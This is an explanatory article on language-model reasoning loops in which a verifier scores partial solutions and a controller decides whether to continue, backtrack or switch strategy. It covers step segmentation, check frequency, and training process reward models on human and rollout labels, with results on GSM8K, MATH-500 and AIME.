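# Step-by-step reasoning with a separate verifier that decides whether to continue, backtrack or change strategy

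## The generator, the verifier and the controller

Step-by-step reasoning with a separate verifier uses a language model to solve problems that take many steps. The model, called the generator, writes one piece of a solution and pauses. The verifier judges the partial solution, and the controller decides whether to continue from it, go back to an earlier point or try another approach. Researchers have built many versions of this loop since the early 2020s, most for mathematics, where a program can compare the final answer with a known one.

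A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. This procedure never removes a token. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) blamed this for much of the trouble that models of the time had with mathematics, because everything after a wrong line builds on the error. Newer models often write a correction later, but the wrong line stays in the text they continue from.

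A model's *chain of thought* is the text in which it works through a problem before it answers. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) points out that this text ordinarily has no set boundaries between one thought and the next. A loop with a verifier needs those boundaries. A *step* is the text between two checks, which may be a line of algebra or a whole paragraph. A *prefix* is the problem plus all the steps kept so far.

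The *generator* is the language model that proposes the next step. The *verifier* judges a step, a prefix or a finished solution. It may be a model trained to output a score, or a general-purpose language model prompted to look for mistakes. The *controller* uses that judgment to choose the next action. It can let the generator continue, stop and submit an answer, *backtrack* (discard one or more steps and resume from an earlier prefix), or *switch strategy* (tell the generator to try a different method). Some controllers are a few lines of code, such as a rule to backtrack whenever the score falls below 0.5, and others are language models. Many papers call the controller a meta-reasoner, and one such system is named Meta-Reasoner. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) uses "reasoner" or "policy model" for the generator and "reward model" for the verifier.

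*Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical decision. A system has a proof whose main argument looks sound, but the central lemma, an intermediate result the proof relies on, is still unverified. The controller could have the system work on the lemma, check the argument so far, or abandon the approach. Each option uses computation, and a bad choice can also keep the system on a failed approach for the rest of the run or discard an answer that was already right.

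The lines of reasoning open to the generator form a tree. The problem is the root, each branch is a possible next step, and each node is a prefix. An ordinary chain of thought follows a single path down the tree. Backtracking means returning to a higher node and taking a different branch.

### A worked example

The Game of 24 is small enough to show every part of the loop. The player must make 24 from four numbers, using each number exactly once and combining them by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. Yao and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on the game, in a format where each step combines two numbers and lists the numbers left.

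In one example, the goal is to make 24 from 4, 4, 10 and 10. The generator proposes 4 + 4 = 8, which leaves 8, 10 and 10. The arithmetic is right, but no combination of these three numbers makes 24. If the verifier flags the dead end, the controller discards this step and returns to the original four numbers. The generator might then propose 10 × 10 = 100, which leaves 4, 4 and 100. Next, 100 − 4 = 96 leaves 4 and 96, and 96 / 4 = 24 reaches the goal.

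Backtracking alone can be slow. The starting numbers allow three different additions (4 + 4, 4 + 10 and 10 + 10), and all three are dead ends. A generator that tends to open with addition could try them all, and the controller would send it back each time without changing how it searches. If the controller switches strategy instead, it tells the generator to work backward from 24. If the last operation is a division by 4, the other three numbers have to make 96, which is 10 × 10 − 4.

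Even this toy problem allows fourteen distinct first steps from 4, 4, 10 and 10, and *Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023) puts the number of distinct expressions for any four numbers at nearly 13,000. A conventional program can check them all in a moment. Written proofs can't be searched exhaustively, because each prefix branches into every passage that a model might write next, so the verifier has to pick out the few branches that deserve more work.

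Early checks matter because many solutions already fail in the first steps. Yao and colleagues found that around 60 percent of GPT-4's chains of thought in the Game of 24 had failed after the first of three steps, or about three words, such as "4 + 9". A verifier that reads only finished solutions would also catch those failures, but only after the generator had written two more useless steps.

### Correct steps and promising prefixes

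Should a verifier pass 4 + 4 = 8? That depends on what it is for. It may judge whether the step is correct, meaning that the line follows from what came before. Or it may judge whether the prefix is promising, meaning that the generator has a good chance of getting from there to a right answer. The two judgments can come apart in both directions:

| First step | Arithmetic | Numbers left | Can they make 24? |
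|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 = 8 | right | 8, 10, 10 | no |
| 10 × 10 = 100 | right | 4, 4, 100 | yes |
| 4 / 4 = 4 | wrong | 4, 10, 10 | yes |

The error in the last row would pass a verifier that checked only the remaining numbers, since 4 + 10 + 10 is 24. In this game, checking the finished equation still catches it, because 4 / 4 + 10 + 10 is 21. Checking only the final number is less reliable for word problems, because a solution with a wrong step in the middle can still pass. Cobbe and colleagues noted that some of their solutions reached the right number by flawed reasoning.

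The verifier in Tree of Thoughts, a search method built on GPT-4, judges how promising each prefix is. GPT-4 labels the prefix "sure", "maybe" or "impossible" with regard to reaching 24, using a few quick trial calculations and common sense about numbers that are too small or too big. Yao and colleagues argue that such labels need only be approximately right to be useful. The labels can be wrong. For example, 4, 4 and 100 can make 24, since (100 − 4) / 4 = 24, but GPT-4 might reject that branch because 100 seems too big.

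The promise of a prefix can be defined more exactly as its *value*, the probability that a given generator, continuing from that prefix, reaches a correct answer. The prefix that leaves 8, 10 and 10 has value zero for any generator. The one that leaves 4, 4 and 100 has a value of 0.9 for a generator that finishes the game from there nine times in ten, and 0.2 for one that finishes it twice in ten. Unlike the correctness of a step, value can depend on the generator, so a verifier that has learned to predict one generator's success may misjudge the prefixes of a stronger or weaker one.

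Surveys of the field distinguish the reward for a single step from the value of a partial solution. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a different symbol for each in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, and Ke and colleagues separate the reward model from a "value model" that estimates future success. In practice the two notions are easy to confuse, because a process reward model, a verifier trained to score each step, can learn either one, depending on the labels in its training data.

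After an arithmetic slip, it makes sense for the controller to discard the line and let the generator try the same idea again. Redoing 4 + 4 = 8 is useless because the sum is already correct, so the controller has to go back to the choice of which numbers to combine.

### Monitoring, control and the price of thinking

Psychologists described a similar division of labor long before language models existed. In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) set out a theory of how people manage their own learning, using a student preparing for an exam as the main example. They split thinking into an object level, which memorizes and recalls, and a meta level, which supervises. Monitoring carries information up to the meta level, and control carries instructions down to start, continue or end an action. A learner who has not yet reached the target chooses a strategy from memory and repeats the cycle.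 In the reasoning loop, the generator corresponds to the object level, the verifier to monitoring and the controller to control.

Nelson and Narens also describe an experiment in which people studied a list at their own pace and were told to stay on each item until they were sure they would get it right. On the test, they recalled 49 percent. They had stopped studying far too early, presumably because they overestimated how well they knew the material. A controller that acts on an overconfident verifier can also be expected to stop too early.

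Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, turned this psychology into algorithms for language models. They argue that systems which generate and then verify should first estimate how hard the problem is and which method suits it. They did not test the proposal experimentally.

Computer scientists came to the same problem from the side of cost. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, treated each step of a search as a decision in its own right, like a move in the game. Their program for the board game Othello soundly beat alpha-beta search, a standard method for game programs, while examining significantly fewer positions with the same evaluation function. Their work of 1991 supplied the general rule, which De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, write as the value of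 a computation *c*. In simplified notation:

VOC(*c*) = E[*U* after *c*] − *U* now − cost(*c*)

Here *U* now is the expected worth of the current best answer, *U* after *c* is the same quantity once the computation *c* has finished, and E averages over the computation's possible results. A system should run the computation with the highest value, and it should stop thinking and answer when no computation has a value above zero.

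Suppose a right answer scores 1 point and running a check deducts 0.1. The controller has two candidate answers, one with a 60 percent chance of being right and the other with a 40 percent chance. A perfect check would raise the expected score from 0.6 to 1, a net gain of 0.3 after the deduction, so the controller should run it. If the chances were 95 and 5 percent, the same check would raise the expected score by only 0.05, which is less than the deduction, so the controller should answer immediately.

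The rule is simple to state but very hard to compute, because the value of one computation depends on the ones that may follow it. A common shortcut values each computation as though it were the last. Callaway, Gul and colleagues show in *Learning to select computations* that this shortcut stops too early when several computations are useful only together. The Game of 24 is such a case: neither 10 × 10 = 100 nor 100 − 4 = 96 gives an answer by itself, so a controller that evaluated one line at a time would count the computation used but no gain, and would stop at the start. Russell and Wefald, whose Othello program did well with this assumption, had themselves shown that it fails in general.

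Current systems therefore use approximations. De Sabbata and colleagues trained language models with a reward equal to the increase in the (log) probability of the correct answer that a chain of thought brings, minus a penalty for each token. The trained models wrote 23 to 32 percent fewer tokens than models trained by STaR, an established method that rewards only correct answers, and generally scored higher. Dahal and colleagues' controller is a language model that reads the options and the remaining budget and makes a qualitative judgment, without a numerical estimate. Its own calls count against the same budget as the work it directs. *MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule to define two common failures. A model overthinks when it continues after further computation has stopped being worthwhile, and it underthinks when it stops while more would still be worthwhile.

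### Choosing among whole solutions

In this line of work, trained verifiers began with Cobbe and colleagues in 2021, who used a simpler setup than the step-by-step loop. They trained a generator, a version of GPT-3, on school word problems, then sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and labeled each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone. They used these labels to train a separate model, the verifier, to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. At test time, the generator wrote 100 solutions to each new problem, and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest. This improved performance about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

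This procedure, called *best-of-N*, samples N complete solutions and keeps the one the verifier scores highest. Sampling more solutions can eventually make results worse, a problem that recurs throughout the field. With the smaller of Cobbe and colleagues' two main generators, results improved up to about 400 samples per problem and then declined. They attribute the decline to the growing risk of finding a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly.

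Cobbe and colleagues' verifier estimated after every token whether the solution would turn out correct. It learned more slowly than a verifier that scored only complete solutions, but ended up better. They still used the scores only to rank finished solutions, whereas a controller uses such scores during generation, when it can still backtrack.

*Majority voting*, also known as self-consistency, samples many solutions and returns the most frequent final answer, so it needs no verifier. It works when correct solutions share the same final answer, as they do when the answer is a single number. In the Game of 24 the answer is an equation, and equations vary more. Yao and colleagues sampled 100 chains of thought per game from GPT-4. A single chain succeeded 4 percent of the time on average and the majority vote 9 percent, yet in 49 percent of the games at least one of the 100 chains was correct.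 A perfect verifier could therefore have raised the success rate from 9 to 49 percent by selecting among the same chains. In the remaining games no chain was correct, so only a change in how the generator searches could help.

Most measurements in this field come from three sets of mathematics problems. GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues released with their verifier, contains 8,500 grade-school word problems that each take two to eight steps to solve. MATH is a larger and harder collection from school competitions, and many papers report results on a 500-problem sample of it called MATH-500. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

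The older benchmarks are now nearly saturated. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated that a model without a verifier would need about 10 quadrillion parameters to solve 80 percent of GSM8K. By 2026, Qwen3-8B, an openly available model with about 8 billion parameters, had scored 92.2 percent on the harder MATH-500 without a controller, in tests by Wen and colleagues. It scored 63.3 percent on the 2024 AIME, which leaves more room for improvement, but that set has only 30 problems, so each one changes the score by more than three percentage points. These benchmarks no longer show how capable the best systems are, but they remain useful for comparing methods if the generator and the amount of computation stay the same while the verifier or the controller changes.

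## What counts as a step and how the generator is paused

A program monitors the generator's output as it is written and pauses generation when a chosen pattern appears, usually a blank line. If the verifier accepts the text so far, the generator resumes from exactly that text. *Improving Math Reasoning through Value-guided Informative Search* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search, run during training, that stops generation at a blank line, the marker that closes the final answer or the token that ends the output, whichever comes first. If none of these appears, generation stops at a length limit.

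### Where to cut

Language models already write blank lines between paragraphs, so splitting the text into steps there takes no extra work. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) reports that the vast majority of published work splits at every blank line. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) tested how well these splits match changes of thought by having three language models vote on 200 blank lines from each of two collections of reasoning text. The models found a change of thought at 33.5 and 28 percent of the blank lines, but inside only 2.5 and 1 percent of the steps. Steps split this way therefore rarely mix two thoughts, but about two splits in three fall in the middle of a thought, so the verifier has to judge an unfinished argument.

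Several projects modify the rule. *Reasoning Jury* cuts only at blank lines that follow the end of a sentence, which works better for code and long algebra, and Wen and colleagues' controller pauses its generator at similar points. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) also splits long paragraphs near words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and merges any piece under 12 words with the one before. A language model can mark the steps instead, but *Reasoning Jury* warns that the marks change from run to run and that the model may alter the text while marking it.

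Any rule based on layout depends on the generator's formatting habits, which training can change. *ExpRL* (2026) cut solutions at "###", a heading mark that its base model wrote by default. After training with rewards for partial solutions, many outputs contained at most one of these marks, which left almost nowhere to cut. The paper attributes this mostly to length clipping during training, since a related model trained without it kept writing the marks.

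Dividing the text by token count avoids the problem of defining a step. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) cuts after a set number of tokens, then moves each cut to the next line break. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use fixed-length blocks in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* because they consider fine-grained steps too hard to define in reasoning models' long chains of thought.

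*AdaptiveStep* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) divides a solution into steps where the generator's confidence drops. It records the probability the generator gave to each token it wrote and cuts at the 2 percent with the lowest probability. In 3 × (1 + 1), for example, confidence might drop just before the model writes the result of 1 + 1. In solutions from one Mistral model, mathematical formulas contained about 4 percent of the tokens but 21 percent of the cuts. Only 2.7 percent of the cuts fell on line breaks, where the usual rule divides a solution.

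The benefit of these cuts is less clear at test time. Liu, Lu and colleagues trained verifiers on steps cut this way and had them choose the best of 64 solutions to GSM8K problems. One verifier reached 90.45 percent when it scored each solution at the low-confidence positions and 90.22 percent when it scored at five random positions. Another did better at the random positions, with 86.96 percent against 85.82. Where the verifier stops to score therefore hardly matters for ranking finished solutions. The cuts did reduce the work of preparing training data, since programs that averaged 14.4 lines needed labels for only 5.69 steps. Position should matter more to a controller that backtracks, because the cut determines how much text it deletes.

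Using the model's confidence to decide where steps end can also produce too many steps. *Believe Your Model* (2026) tried a related rule, based on how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and had to add a minimum step length because the steps were far too short.

### What step length trades off

Short steps let the verifier locate an error more precisely, so the controller deletes less correct work. If the verifier rejects a page-long step, any correct work on that page is deleted too. However, shorter steps require more verifier calls. Chains of thought from the reasoning models QwQ and Qwen3 routinely run to 50 or 70 steps when divided by the rule in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*. In *TRACES* (2026), a small commercial model took around a second to label a step by type, which would add about a minute to each such solution.

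A short step also gives the verifier little to judge. "Let x be the number of apples" is neither right nor wrong, and it barely changes the chance of reaching a correct answer. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that one verifier's score changed by less than 1 percent of its range across two steps in over half of cases.

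Longer chunks keep the search tree shallow. With four options at each of 12 steps, the tree has almost 17 million complete paths. If the generator branches only once every three steps, each path has four branching points and the tree has 256 complete paths.

How often to check depends on how often the generator goes wrong. Suppose that a solution takes 12 steps, that each step is right with probability *p*, and that a perfect verifier checks after every *g* steps. When it finds an error, the controller deletes everything since the last check. On average the generator then writes 12/*p*^*g* steps, and the verifier makes 12/(*g* × *p*^*g*) calls:

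| Chance that a step is right | Verifier checks | Steps written | Verifier calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | every step | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| 95% | every 4 steps | 14.7 | 3.7 |
| 50% | every step | 24 | 24 |
| 50% | every 4 steps | 192 | 48 |

For the reliable generator, checking less often cuts the number of calls by 70 percent and increases the amount of writing by only 17 percent. For the unreliable one, it doubles the number of calls and increases the writing eightfold, because most four-step blocks contain an error and the generator has to restart them.

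### How often to check: the experiments

Chen and colleagues tested this trade-off with real models, counting the text up to a blank line as one step. Their search keeps a fixed number of prefixes. It extends each by *g* − 1 steps without a check, then samples several alternatives for the next step, and the verifier scores them all and keeps the best. With *g* = 1 this is beam search, a standard method that checks after every step. When *g* equals the length of the whole solution, it becomes best-of-N.

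A larger *g* saves computation mainly in the generator. With four alternatives at each branching point, beam search writes four steps for every step it keeps. With *g* = 3, the generator writes two unchecked steps and then four alternatives for the third, or six steps for every three it keeps. This halves the number of steps written per step kept and cuts verifier calls by two-thirds. A search that checks less often also branches less often, so the results reflect both changes.

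The best interval differed between generators, roughly as the calculation above suggests. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the strongest of the three, did best on MATH-500 with a check every three steps. It reached about 88 percent with a quarter of the computation that beam search needed for 87.5 percent. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did best with a check every two steps and lost accuracy at four. Llama-3.2-3B, which has no special training in mathematics, needed a check after every step on MATH-500.

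Within MATH, harder problems needed more frequent checks, but on the AIME, which is harder still, all three generators tended to do better with rarer checks once they had a medium or large budget. Chen and colleagues suggest that broader exploration helps on AIME problems, or that the verifier's step scores are less reliable there. If the second explanation is right, frequent checks help only where the verifier scores steps reliably. Consistent with this, a 7-billion-parameter verifier that checked every two steps beat a 1.5-billion-parameter one that checked every step, though only at high budgets.

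They then tuned the interval separately for each difficulty level and budget, using 250 other problems. With a budget of 64 solutions per problem, the method scored 90.1 percent on MATH-500, against 87.0 for beam search and 87.6 for best-of-N, with about half the computation. A variant of beam search that runs several independent trees scored 89.2, so the gain over the strongest alternative was less than a point, or about five problems. The method also relied on MATH's difficulty labels, which new problems don't have.

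For long chains of thought, the best interval was much longer. Wang and colleagues tried blocks from 16 to 16,384 tokens on the 2024 AIME, with a small model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Blocks of 4,096 tokens worked best at all three budgets, and accuracy declined with smaller blocks. Their guided solutions averaged about 11,200 tokens across four contests, so a typical solution had around three blocks. The verifier's computation can't explain this result, since it was far less than 1 percent of the total at that block size. Smaller blocks may do worse because prefixes that differ by only a few tokens have nearly the same value, so the verifier's errors determine which one is kept.

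### Getting different next steps

Going back is useless if the generator writes the same step again. Variety usually comes from *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly each token is chosen. At temperature 1, the program draws tokens with the model's own probabilities. If two tokens have probabilities of 90 and 10 percent, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 99 and 1 percent, and a temperature of 2 changes them to about 75 and 25 percent. In their adaptive tests, Chen and colleagues sampled four alternatives at temperature 0.8.

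Liu, Wu and colleagues note that choosing tokens at random often produces differently worded versions of the same reasoning path. If a generator starts with one particular method 90 percent of the time, all four candidates will use that method in about two cases out of three. A program that removes exact duplicates would still keep both "10 × 10 = 100" and "multiply the tens to get 100". Raising the temperature makes both rare ideas and careless errors more likely.

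Sampling more candidates from the same prefix has limited value for the same reason. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, extra branches improved accuracy little for the same total computation, and using that computation for a larger verifier helped more. Wang and colleagues note that blocks sampled from one prefix are correlated, and they keep several prefixes active.

A controller can also change the generator's instructions. *Searching Meta Reasoning Skeleton to Guide LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Wang and Yao, 2025) uses a prompt for each of seven strategies to guide successive steps: take the next step, reflect on earlier work, explore, decompose the problem, summarize, recall knowledge, or answer. A controller could also send the same prefix with several of these prompts to get several candidates for the next step.

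### What the generator sees after a rejection

The controller can delete a rejected step or keep it in the context with the verifier's reason for rejecting it. Deletion restores the earlier prefix exactly, but leaves the generator no record of the failure. A generator with an 80 percent chance of writing 4 + 4 = 8 has the same chance on the next attempt, and about half the time it will write that step three more times in a row. A note that the remaining numbers, 8, 10 and 10, can't make 24 might prevent this.

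Keeping failed work in the prompt can make a model's next attempt worse. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on 11 reasoning models. Each model solved problems from scratch, and then again with one or two incorrect solutions in its prompt and an instruction to check them first. On competition mathematics, accuracy fell by around 10 to 20 percentage points for most of the open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. On a harder subset of the Game of 24, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 78 percent to 43 percent with one wrong solution in the prompt and to 25 percent with two. Its new solutions also resembled the wrong ones in structure. GPT-5's accuracy fell much less, by under one point on selected AIME problems from 2024 and about six points on those from 2025.

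Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not remove the effect. When their own checks had correctly rejected the solution, Nvidia's Nemotron models largely recovered and sometimes did better than from scratch, but OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its normal accuracy. These tests used complete failed solutions and a warning that gave no reason, so a single rejected step with a specific reason may do less harm.

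Cheng and colleagues also had the model write a new high-level strategy and use it to filter the failed solution, keeping only the steps it judged correct and useful. This brought Qwen3-32B back to its normal accuracy on a set of science questions, but only about halfway back on one mathematics contest, and it at least doubled the computation. Training GPT-OSS-20B to start afresh after finding an error raised its score on the selected 2024 AIME problems from 17.5 to 40.6 percent, still short of the 51.9 percent it scored with no failed solution in its context. The trained model also made less use of correct solutions. For easily misled models, it is probably safer to delete the failed text and change the prompt before the next attempt.

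### Models that hide their reasoning

All of these methods need a program that can stop the generator partway, read its text, edit it and resume. Researchers can do this with open-weight models on their own machines. Commercial reasoning models often don't allow it. OpenAI, for example, withholds its reasoning models' raw chain of thought and returns only the finished answer, sometimes with a summary of the reasoning. The summary may omit the line that contains the error, and the model can't resume from the summary as it could from the original text.

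Some methods need more access to the generator than others. Wen and colleagues' controller needs only a readable chain of thought to which it can append short prompts. AdaptiveStep also needs the probability of each token, and Zhang and colleagues' system chooses its prompts from the generator's hidden states, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text.

A controller can still treat a complete answer as one step and include a failed answer in a new request, as Cheng and colleagues did with GPT-5 and Gemini. The model must then generate another full solution after each rejection. The controller can also request one visible step at a time, but each request may start a new round of hidden reasoning about the whole problem. The user pays for this reasoning even though the verifier has no access to it.

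## Training a verifier on labelled steps

Building a process reward model (PRM), a verifier that scores each step, requires solutions split into steps, a label for each step, a loss function, and a rule for combining the step scores into one score for the whole solution. Researchers disagree mostly about the labels, which can come from people, other language models or final answers.

### From labels to scores

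Training usually starts with a model that already does mathematics well. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, replaced the layer that predicts the next token with a small one that outputs a score at the end of each step. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024) kept the original layer, trained the model to predict one extra token after each step, and used that token's probability as the score.

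Either way, the verifier scores every step in one pass over the text. These models read from left to right, so the score of step 3 can't depend on step 4. Each step in a finished solution therefore gets the same score it would have received if a controller had paused the generator after that step. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) checked this in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* by changing the text after a step, and the step's score stayed the same.

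For a step with label *y* (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and score *r* between 0 and 1, the usual loss is the cross-entropy:

loss = −[*y* log *r* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *r*)]

Training adjusts the verifier to reduce the total cross-entropy loss over all labelled steps. A score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss if the step is labelled "right" and 2.3 if it is labelled "wrong", so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. If 70 percent of the steps that the verifier can't distinguish are labelled "right", the loss is lowest when they all score 0.7. The trained score therefore estimates the probability that a step is labelled "right", and its meaning depends on what the label records.

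An outcome reward model (ORM) uses the same loss, but its only label is whether the final answer is right. Cobbe and colleagues' 2021 verifier is an ORM. Its score partway through a solution estimates the value of the prefix. A PRM trained on judgments of whether each step is correct instead estimates the chance that the steps so far contain no error.

### Human labels

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first comprehensive comparison of feedback on reasoning steps with feedback on final answers. It used the grade-school problems of GSM8K. Annotators saw a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. A major mistake was a step that was false or that had to be undone for the solution to succeed. By this definition, 4 + 4 = 8 in the Game of 24 example would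 be a mistake, although the arithmetic is right. The team labelled the steps before the marked step "correct", and that step and all later ones "incorrect". After discarding unreliable annotations, they had 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions.

They compared generators trained only on final answers with generators trained to imitate human-written solutions, and they varied how the system chose among 96 samples. The reasoning error in the table is the share of solutions with a correct final answer in which people found at least one wrong step.

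| Generator learned from | Selection by | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Training on final answers alone gave nearly the same final-answer error and used a few tokens of supervision per problem instead of hundreds, but more of the correct answers came from faulty reasoning. One solution, about a man who uses six face masks a day, reached the correct total for two days after stating that "there are 2 days in a day". The reasoning-error rates are rough estimates, because they come from 200 problems per model and the annotators often disagreed. Counting only mistakes that both annotators found lowers the 19.8 percent rate to 7.9 percent, and counting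 mistakes that either found raises it to 31.7 percent.

The last two rows compare the verifiers directly and differ by less than a point on both measures. The ORM had apparently learned to check steps by itself. Its scores matched the human step labels 85 percent of the time, but matched the outcome labels it had trained on only 77 percent. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

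Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model (GPT-4), harder problems (MATH) and far more labels. Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first error. They could see the correct final answer but not a reference solution, since seeing one might have biased them toward one method. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The team reached that number of problems by moving 4,500 from MATH's test set into training. The remaining 500 test problems are the MATH-500 benchmark.

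The team mostly showed the labelers solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the PRM must have missed at least one error in each. This is a form of *active learning*, in which the model being trained is used to choose the next examples to label. As a result, only 14 percent of the labeled solutions reached the right answer, although 73 percent of the labeled steps were correct.

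GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of the 500 problems. The PRM's choice was right for 78.2 percent of the problems, the ORM's for 72.4 percent and the majority vote for 69.6 percent. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the PRM scored 72.9 percent, the ORM 63.8 percent and the majority vote 61.3 percent.

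The two verifiers learned from different solutions, so these figures don't isolate the effect of step labels. The ORM's training set was about ten times larger and contained none of the PRM's solutions. It was also sampled uniformly, while the PRM's set emphasized convincing errors. The ORM's labels came from final answers, so a solution that reached the right answer by bad reasoning counted as correct.

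The team therefore ran a controlled version with much smaller models, using the large PRM in place of human labelers. The small verifiers all trained on the same solutions with different kinds of labels. Those trained on step labels did best at every dataset size. Those trained on a single right-or-wrong label per solution from the large PRM came second, ahead of those trained on a check of the final answer. The gap between second and third shows the harm done by solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and the gap between first and second shows the benefit of knowing where the error is. In the same setup, active learning was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labeling random solutions.

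Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference from the 2022 study to the amount of data. In their curves, a small amount of process supervision performs about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and the earlier PRM was trained on only 1,560 solutions.

### Labels from rollouts

Human labels on this scale are too expensive for most groups. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) instead computed labels from *rollouts*, which are complete continuations that a language model samples from a prefix. A program compares each rollout's final answer with the known answer. The *soft* label of a step is the fraction of rollouts after it that reach the known answer, and the *hard* label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise.

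Suppose 6 of 8 rollouts succeed from the prefix before a step, and 1 of 8 from the prefix after it. The soft label falls from 0.75 to 0.125, so the step was probably bad. The hard label stays at 1 because at least one rollout still succeeds, so it doesn't reflect the drop.

The label also depends on chance. If the true success rate after a step is one in eight, all eight rollouts will fail about 34 percent of the time, and the step will get a hard label of 0. If a problem is so hard that only 5 percent of continuations succeed even after correct steps, eight rollouts will label a correct step as wrong about two times in three.

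Wang, Li and colleagues gave hard labels to the steps of about 440,000 solutions, using eight rollouts per step. They labeled 160 steps from GSM8K by hand and found that hard labels from four rollouts were right for 86 percent of them. More rollouts lowered the accuracy, since each extra rollout is another chance to reach the right answer after a wrong step.

The Math-Shepherd verifier chose among 256 solutions to each MATH-500 problem. With Llama 2 70B as the generator, it scored 44.5 percent, against 40.4 for an outcome reward model (ORM) and 39.4 for majority voting. With DeepSeek 67B its lead was smaller: it scored 47.0 percent, against 45.3 for the ORM and 45.4 for majority voting. It also beat a verifier trained on PRM800K. The paper attributes this partly to its larger dataset and partly to the fact that GPT-4 wrote the solutions in PRM800K, which differ from those the Llama models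 write.

Eight rollouts after each of 16 steps add up to 128 complete continuations for one solution. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduced this with a method called OmegaPRM, which looks only for the first error and finds it by binary search. Take a 16-step solution whose first error is in step 7:

1. Rollouts from the end of step 8 all fail, so the error is in steps 1 to 8.
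2. Some rollouts from the end of step 4 succeed, so it is in steps 5 to 8.
3. Some rollouts from the end of step 6 succeed, which leaves steps 7 and 8.
4. Rollouts from the end of step 7 all fail, so step 7 contains the error.

The binary search takes 32 rollouts instead of 128. In general, for *M* steps with *k* rollouts per check, it needs on the order of *k* log *M* rollouts, while the exhaustive method needs *kM*. It assumes that all rollouts started after the first error fail and that at least one started before it succeeds. If the generator corrects its own mistakes, the search can continue in the wrong half of the steps.

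OmegaPRM also saves its rollouts and searches them one by one, starting with those that reached a wrong answer from a promising prefix. With the same amount of computation, it produced 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 from the exhaustive method. The team trained on a tenth of the 15 million.

In the paper's main result, the method raised a version of Gemini Pro from 51 to 69.4 percent on MATH-500. Most of that gain came from sampling 64 solutions, since a plain majority vote among them scored 67.2 percent. Weighting each vote by the verifier's score added the other 2.2 points. When the verifier was trained on PRM800K's human labels instead, the weighting added only 0.4 points to the plain vote.

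### What rollout labels measure

A rollout label estimates the value of a prefix for one generator. The label can be too high for a wrong step if the generator later notices the error or reaches the right number by luck, and too low for a correct step if the generator is too weak to finish the problem. Zhang and colleagues tested how much these errors matter by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from different sources. The two middle rows of the table use the same 860,000 solutions.

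| Source of the labels | Training samples | Accuracy when choosing the best of 8 | Score for finding the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd's rollouts | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| The Qwen team's rollouts | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| A language model's judgments | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The third column averages seven benchmarks, and the fourth comes from ProcessBench, which tests whether a verifier can find the first wrong step. The verifier trained on human labels was by far the best at finding errors and used the smallest dataset, even on olympiad problems harder than any in PRM800K. The one trained on the Qwen team's rollout labels was slightly better at choosing among finished solutions. None of the four verifiers matched majority voting, which scored 66.2.

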